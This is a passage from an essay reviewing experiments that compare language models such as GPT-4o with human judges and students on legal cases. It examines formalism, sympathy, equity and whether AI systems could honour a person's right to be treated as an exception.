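The first row matters most because the precedent favors upholding the conviction, while sympathy for the defendant favors overturning it. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, a rate 60 percentage points higher than the judges'. In the other three rows, its rate was within 16 points of theirs.

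The judges' 40% appears to be four judges out of ten, so the 60-point gap is uncertain even though it is statistically significant. Neither theory explains why the judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction twice as often when the precedent favoured the defendant as when it supported the conviction. Nearly all of their sympathy effect comes from the versions where the precedent supported the conviction, and in the other two, sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants fared almost equally.

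GPT-4o was also less formalist than the first row suggests. When the precedent supported overturning the conviction, GPT-4o still upheld it in 76% of runs. The precedent changed the rate at which GPT-4o upheld the conviction by 22 percentage points, compared with about 32 for the students. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may lean towards upholding convictions because appeal courts uphold most decisions. The experiment also treated the precedent as persuasive rather than binding, so following it was optional.

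No explanation in any group gave sympathy as a reason. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, and the judges in 61% of theirs. Someone who read only the judges' opinions therefore could not have noticed that the defendant's character had affected the outcome.

### Prompting the model to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to bring GPT-4o closer to the human judges. In one, they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, so neither the defendant nor the precedent made much difference.

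They then told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account because real judges often do. It acknowledged Horvat's work for reconciliation but wrote that this did not reduce the gravity of the crimes. The instruction produced no sympathy effect and removed the effect of the precedent. The model's results moved slightly closer to the judges' on average, but only because it became worse at following the law.

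Another attempt used Lon Fuller's 1949 story in which five judges, each with a different legal philosophy, decide the case of cave explorers who killed and ate a companion to survive. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would overturn it and one would not decide. But when the researchers told GPT-4o to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When told to reason as a legal realist, it discussed the ruling's wider consequences, then used them to defend the existing rule.

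Only one prompt produced a sympathy effect, and it asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar rather than decide the appeal as a judge. The paper presents this result as more like human judging. As the paper describes it, however, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what sympathy would predict.

### Other models and the limits of the experiment

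The researchers repeated the experiment 14 times, using six other models and different temperature settings. In 12 of the repeats, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1, and in one of them the precedent had the opposite of its expected effect.

Gemini 3 Pro's rates were closer to the students' than to the judges' but far from both, differing from the judges' by about 60 points on average and from the students' by 33. A model that always followed the precedent would differ by about 58 and 34 points, so Gemini 3 Pro was probably close to perfect formalism. GPT-4o's rates were much closer to both groups', differing by 21 and 11 points.

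Llama 4 Scout did show sympathy in the same direction as the judges, and GPT-4.1 did so in one of its two repeats. Gemini 2.5 Pro once showed the reverse. These models could read the full documents, while GPT-4o had to work from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the judgment alone was nearly twice its length limit. By Posner and Saran's account, the subtle cues about the defendant appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. This does not fit their suggestion that the summaries may have removed those cues. GPT-4o also mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work when asked about sympathy. The summaries may still have lost legal detail, which could explain why the precedent had a limited effect.

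The 100 runs measure how much one model's answers vary, so they are not comparable to 100 judges, who differ in experience and outlook. When the researchers repeated the runs later with the same settings, 24 of the 100 decisions changed. The overall pattern held, but a defendant would care about the decision in their own case.

Whether the judges were wrong to react to the defendant is debatable. A judge could argue that remorse is weak evidence of what someone intended at the time, and that intention matters to guilt, but no judge gave that reason. The defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, so the experiment can't show which difference influenced the judges.

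### A car accident and a cap on damages

Because war crimes appeals are unusual, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case, one that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger is severely injured while a friend is driving. A court values the pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment at $750,000. Nebraska law would allow the full amount, but Kansas law at the time would cap it at $250,000. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

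The answer depends on where the passenger sues. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the judge decides which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and uses that state's law. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied which person was more sympathetic, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

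GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party did not affect the model or the judges. The table shows where the judges departed from the expected answer.

| Court | Expected law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 |
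| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 |

The 52% figure is close to chance, but 48 of the 61 judges were in South Dakota, where the expected answer is open to dispute. Under the standard there, judges must consider the place of the injury, the place of the conduct that caused it, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. Posner and Saran doubt that a judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident was necessarily wrong. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer.

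The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although applying it was the expected answer in 46%. Both Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided it said openly that public policy justified an exception, and their decisions are the clearest examples of equity in the experiment. They may have wanted a badly injured person to receive full compensation, whether or not that person was likeable. That is easier to defend as a reason for a decision than sympathy for a particular party. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for violating the right to a jury trial.

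Some departures came from legal mistakes rather than a sense of justice. In South Dakota, 14 of the 26 judges who gave an unexpected answer had misunderstood the law on where the parties lived and counted the driver's move to another state after the accident, which should not have mattered. This mistake was more common where it avoided the cap (9 of 23 judges) than where it led to the cap (5 of 25). Some judges may have been less careful when the mistake produced the result they wanted, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

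Other models varied more than GPT-5:

| Model | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

None of the models showed a sympathy effect. Like the judges, the two Llama models and GPT-4o avoided the cap more than the law required. In a third of its unexpected rulings for Nebraska, GPT-4o mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, so it was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. A model can therefore score 50% by rigidly following the wrong rule.

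### Following the law or doing justice

In both experiments, the researchers told most of the models to decide as judges but didn't tell them what judging well means. Katz and Zamir (2026) varied that instruction in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. In six experiments, they compared the decisions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short written cases with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The study covered about 50,000 decisions.

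Human participants balanced the rule against the justice of the case, but the models did not. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, while those told to decide by justice disregarded the rules. Asking for reasons or providing precedents made little difference. Telling the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist but still much more rigid than people.

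Katz and Zamir's models could evidently decide by justice when told to. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's formalism in *Judge AI* came from an inability to see what was unjust about a result. Katz and Zamir's models seem to have treated law and justice as alternative sets of instructions, whereas a human judge has the difficult task of accounting for both.

In an earlier study of people, *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz illustrated such a conflict by asking whether leaving plastic dispensers of drinking water outdoors counted as "littering" under a legal definition. The water was for hikers in one version and for drug smugglers in the other. The dispensers and the definition were the same in both, so a formalist should reach the same answer, but a judge who wanted to do justice might be reluctant to punish someone for helping thirsty hikers.

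In that study, 300 laypeople favoured the more sympathetic person in all four cases, and 339 legal practitioners did so in two. Sympathy affected both groups less when Katz told them to focus on the plain meaning of the words than when the instruction was to consider the drafter's intention or the best policy. People, like the models, can therefore become more formalist on request, but the request reduced the influence of sympathy on people, while an instruction to follow the law largely removed considerations of justice from the models' answers.

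The littering case also shows why sympathy and equity are hard to separate. Preferring hikers to smugglers may be a prejudice about who deserves help, or it may reflect the purpose of the law, if lawmakers wanted to stop people from dumping rubbish and never thought about water left for travellers. But the argument from purpose would also apply to water left for smugglers, so a judge who accepted it only for hikers would be showing sympathy rather than equity.

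Katz's group has found similar rigidity outside the courtroom. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people in an experiment on contracts sometimes gave up their rights, or shared a loss, when the other side was in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never agreed to share a loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right. This rigidity is more troubling than ignoring sympathy in a war crimes appeal, because someone who is owed money can be generous without an exception to the law.

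### Newer models and real sentences

The models Katz and Zamir tested are now old, and newer ones seem better at weighing circumstances, at least when the law requires it. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. Lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment in each case and added two flawed ones. One applied the statute regardless of the circumstances, and the other relied on the story of the case without proper legal grounds.

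The researchers then had models decide 128 of the cases and checked which of the three judgments each outcome most resembled. The table gives the results for the four commercial models.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
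| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |

When these four models erred, they tended to be too rigid. Of their outcomes, 39 were closest to the rigid judgment and 14 to the ungrounded one. Gemini's split was seven to five, which could easily be chance. Other language models don't all share this tendency. Three models with downloadable weights more often relied on grounds that the law or the evidence did not support.

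These results are much better than those in *LLMs on Trial*, where even the best model's sentences were off by nearly four years on average. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because *JusticeAxis* gave the models the relevant statutes and similar precedents, and an outcome could be closest to the court's without matching it exactly. GPT-5.6 matched the exact sentence 85% of the time. The cases were also public, so a model might have seen some of them in training, although *JusticeAxis* changed the names and withheld the outcomes.

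The two kinds of test also measure different things. Criminal courts are supposed to consider circumstances such as culpability and harm when they choose a sentence, so a model can take them into account without departing from the law. In Katz and Zamir's cases, the rule conflicts with justice, so a model that does well on the sentencing tests could still refuse to make any exceptions.

### The case for treating everyone by the same rule

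Formalists can point out that judges sympathize with some defendants more than others. A defendant who is articulate or resembles the judge may get more sympathy, and people who lose because the judge disliked them will rarely find out. Horvat and Vuković had the same legal case. If judges were more likely to free one than the other because of how each behaved after the war, their decisions look less fair than GPT-4o's.

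Rules also let people predict how they will be treated, provided that different judges apply them in the same way. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The judges' sentences varied significantly more than the models', so a defendant's punishment would depend more on which judge heard the case.

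Some evidence also suggests that following a narrow rule can help defendants. New York law required judges to decide bail only on flight risk. *Judge AI* cites a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a statistical model predicted flight risk better than the judges did, partly because many judges also considered how serious the crime was. Using the model could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. But few legal questions can be answered with a single prediction that someone can check later.

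Ignoring sympathy removes only one source of unequal treatment, and a model that gives the same answer on every run may still treat litigants differently. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) cites work by Jonathan Choi, who reworded five legal questions 2,000 times each and found that models' answers were unreliable. If two tenants describe the same late payment in different words, a model might apply the same lease differently. Models can also react to irrelevant details, as they did in the tests of criminal sentencing, or favour whoever has the stronger advocate.

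An AI judge's instructions can also change its decisions. Lawfare, a website about law and security, describes a test of two AI systems on recent US Supreme Court cases about abortion and affirmative action. By default, both systems followed the older precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When prompted to use originalism, which interprets the Constitution by its original meaning, both overruled those precedents. Using the same prompt for every litigant might treat them equally, but whoever wrote the prompt would already have made the most important decision.

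### The case for discretion

The main argument for discretion is that the people who write rules cannot foresee every case. A lease that allows eviction when rent is four days late may deal reasonably with careless tenants, but its author may never have thought about a tenant who was in hospital when the rent was due. A judge who excuses the delay, where the law allows it, corrects for this gap, and the reason for doing so does not depend on liking the tenant.

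*Judge AI* makes a different argument, that GPT-4o is probably the worse judge because it decided like the students, and most people would not want students as judges. Posner repeated the point in a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, where he asked the audience whether they would want law students to be judges. The argument is weak because students' inexperience does not make every difference between them and judges a fault in the students. They might be worse at managing a trial but better at ignoring a defendant's personality. The students were not pure formalists either, since 63% mentioned policy in their reasons, compared with 16% of judges and none of GPT-4o's runs.

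A better argument is that humans should keep the power to make exceptions. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) say that using language models to interpret laws is politically illegitimate because it cuts off human discretion. People can criticize a judge's decision and, in some systems, vote the judge out. In the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School describes, Posner similarly said that in evenly balanced cases a human should "flip the coin so we can argue about it". This objection would remain even if a model made the same exceptions as a wise judge.

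AI could also change what people expect of courts. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) contrasts "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice". Re and Solow-Niederman predict that AI will encourage a shift toward codified justice because it is efficient and at least appears impartial. If they are right, judges who make exceptions, even good ones, may increasingly look inconsistent compared with a machine that makes none.

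The experiments support neither side completely, because they tested different things under the name of sympathy. Horvat's later work for reconciliation has little to do with whether earlier military support was a crime, so a model that ignored it when deciding guilt was not obviously wrong. That work could reasonably matter to the sentence, but the sentence was not at issue on appeal. The hospital stay, however, bears directly on whether the tenant was at fault. Katz and Zamir's results, which concern conflicts between a rule and the justice of the case itself, are therefore a better reason to worry about AI judges than those in *Judge AI*.

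### The right to be an exception

Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024) argue in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception* that people have a right to judgments of their character and future behaviour that are properly sensitive to their individuality. They ask whether a language model can honour that right.

Their doubt comes from how models learn. A model attributes beliefs, desires and intentions to people by recognizing patterns in text that usually does not include the person in question. It may therefore judge a case by its similarity to others, when the person's point is that the case is different. A human can instead use empathy to try to imagine the situation from that person's side. Kidder and colleagues accept that models predict well, but propose that empathy matters apart from prediction, as a way of taking seriously a person's claim to be different.

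Suppose a landlord wants to know whether a tenant who paid rent late will do so again. Most tenants with the same record may do so. This tenant says that it happened only once, because of an operation, and that a sister will pay the rent if it happens again. A system that relied only on the payment record would miss what makes this tenant different.

However, a language model can read the tenant's reply, which weakens the argument. The prompt can include information about this tenant even if the training data doesn't. Human judges also learn about people mostly from other cases, and they have never met the tenant before. If the objection is that a model can only compare the tenant with others, those who make it need to show that empathy involves more than careful comparison using better information.

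Human empathy is also selective. Participants in Katz's littering case found it easier to excuse someone who helped hikers than someone who helped smugglers. If a right to be an exception depends on a judge's ability to imagine someone's life, it may protect people whose lives the judge can easily imagine, while those who most need an exception could be the least likely to get one.

Kidder and colleagues leave open whether empathy is valuable in itself or only because it leads to better decisions. If its value is practical, researchers could test the claim by giving people and models the same unusual explanations, some true and some false, and comparing how well they identify the real exceptions. If empathy is valuable in itself, no test score would answer the objection. A tenant could win before an AI judge and still have missed something important, a hearing from someone who understands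 what it means to lose a home. Such a hearing is plausibly part of procedural fairness, but a human judge with a few minutes for each eviction may not provide it either.

*Judge AI* describes one compromise, in which AI decides low-stakes disputes that call for mechanical rules and human judges review the results. A tenant who had been in hospital could then ask a judge to consider that, but only if the tenant knew it might matter and was willing to mention it. In simulated legal consultations, models gathered less information from clients who gave short answers or deferred to the lawyer, so the people with the best reasons for an exception might lose without anyone hearing those reasons.
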